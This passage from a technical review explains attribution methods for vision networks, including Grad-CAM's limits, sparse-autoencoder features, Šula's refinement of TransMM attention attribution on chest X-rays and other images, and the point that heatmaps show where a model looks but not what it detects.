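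Scoring a deeper layer means assuming that a feature's position in the layer matches the place in the photograph that caused it. A unit in the last layer can respond to a large part of the image, so an enlarged Grad-CAM map may mark a dog's nose when the evidence also came from its ears. The map also doesn't explain how the earlier layers combined the pixels into features.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

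Even a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns, so its score may not correspond to one feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate such mixtures. It takes the list of numbers $h$ that represents, say, one patch in a vision transformer, and rewrites it as a much longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero:

$$z=\max(0,\,W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

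Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k|z_k|$. The first term keeps the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to the original $h$, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. $z$ typically has 8 to 64 times as many entries as $h$, so each can specialise in one pattern, such as a texture or an object part.

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) uses these features to improve TransMM, a method that multiplies a transformer's attention weights by their gradients and combines the results across layers. For each patch, Šula multiplies every feature's strength by the gradient of the class score in the direction of that feature, so a feature counts only if it is present and affects the class score. The combined result raises or lowers the attention that TransMM assigns to the patch.

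Šula tested the change on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural photographs, with two vision transformers. Compared with plain TransMM, the correlation between patch scores and the effect of removing patches rose by 9.7 to 43.0%. A measure of whether differences in score match differences in effect rose by 10.5 to 34.8%, and a deletion test improved by 1.8 to 10.8%. No result got worse. The percentages are relative gains, so a correlation that rose from 0.10 to 0.143 would count as a 43% gain. They also don't show how the method compares with IG, because the baseline is TransMM.

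Multiplying feature strengths by gradients does not by itself add much. Summing the products over all features would give the gradient times the autoencoder's reconstruction (apart from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$), which is Gradient×Input at a hidden layer. The benefit must come from what the autoencoder filters out or from how Šula's method turns the products into corrections. In separate tests, Šula found that neither the features nor the gradients were enough alone.

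Using an autoencoder adds the assumption that the features it finds are ones the network really uses. Interventions partly support this, since switching particular features on or off in CLIP changes its predictions in expected ways. But the autoencoder's reconstructions lose information. Šula cites an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model, ran on reconstructed internal values and performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

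Researchers usually interpret an internal feature by looking at the patches where it is strongest, but this can mislead because attention mixes information from the whole image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) applies attribution methods to a feature's strength to find the patches that cause it. One CLIP feature that seemed to detect open mouths also needed eyes and a nose, so the paper describes it as a "roaring face" feature. Inserting the patches found by attribution restored features more effectively than inserting the patches where the features were strongest. Attribution to the input therefore remains useful for internal features, because it shows which parts of the picture a feature depends on.

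### Where the evidence is and what the network detects

The studies with people in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) support the related criticism that heatmaps show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. This applies to most of the methods above, including Šula's, which uses learned features in the calculation but still produces one score per patch. If a heatmap highlights a mouth, the network may be detecting teeth, an open mouth or a whole roaring face. Networks that detect each of these would fail on different photographs, and a user could not tell which network they had from a better-shaped highlight.

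Showing the features themselves could help, but someone then has to name them. "Open mouth" seemed a reasonable name for the feature that Han and colleagues examined, but it no longer did once they checked which patches caused the feature.
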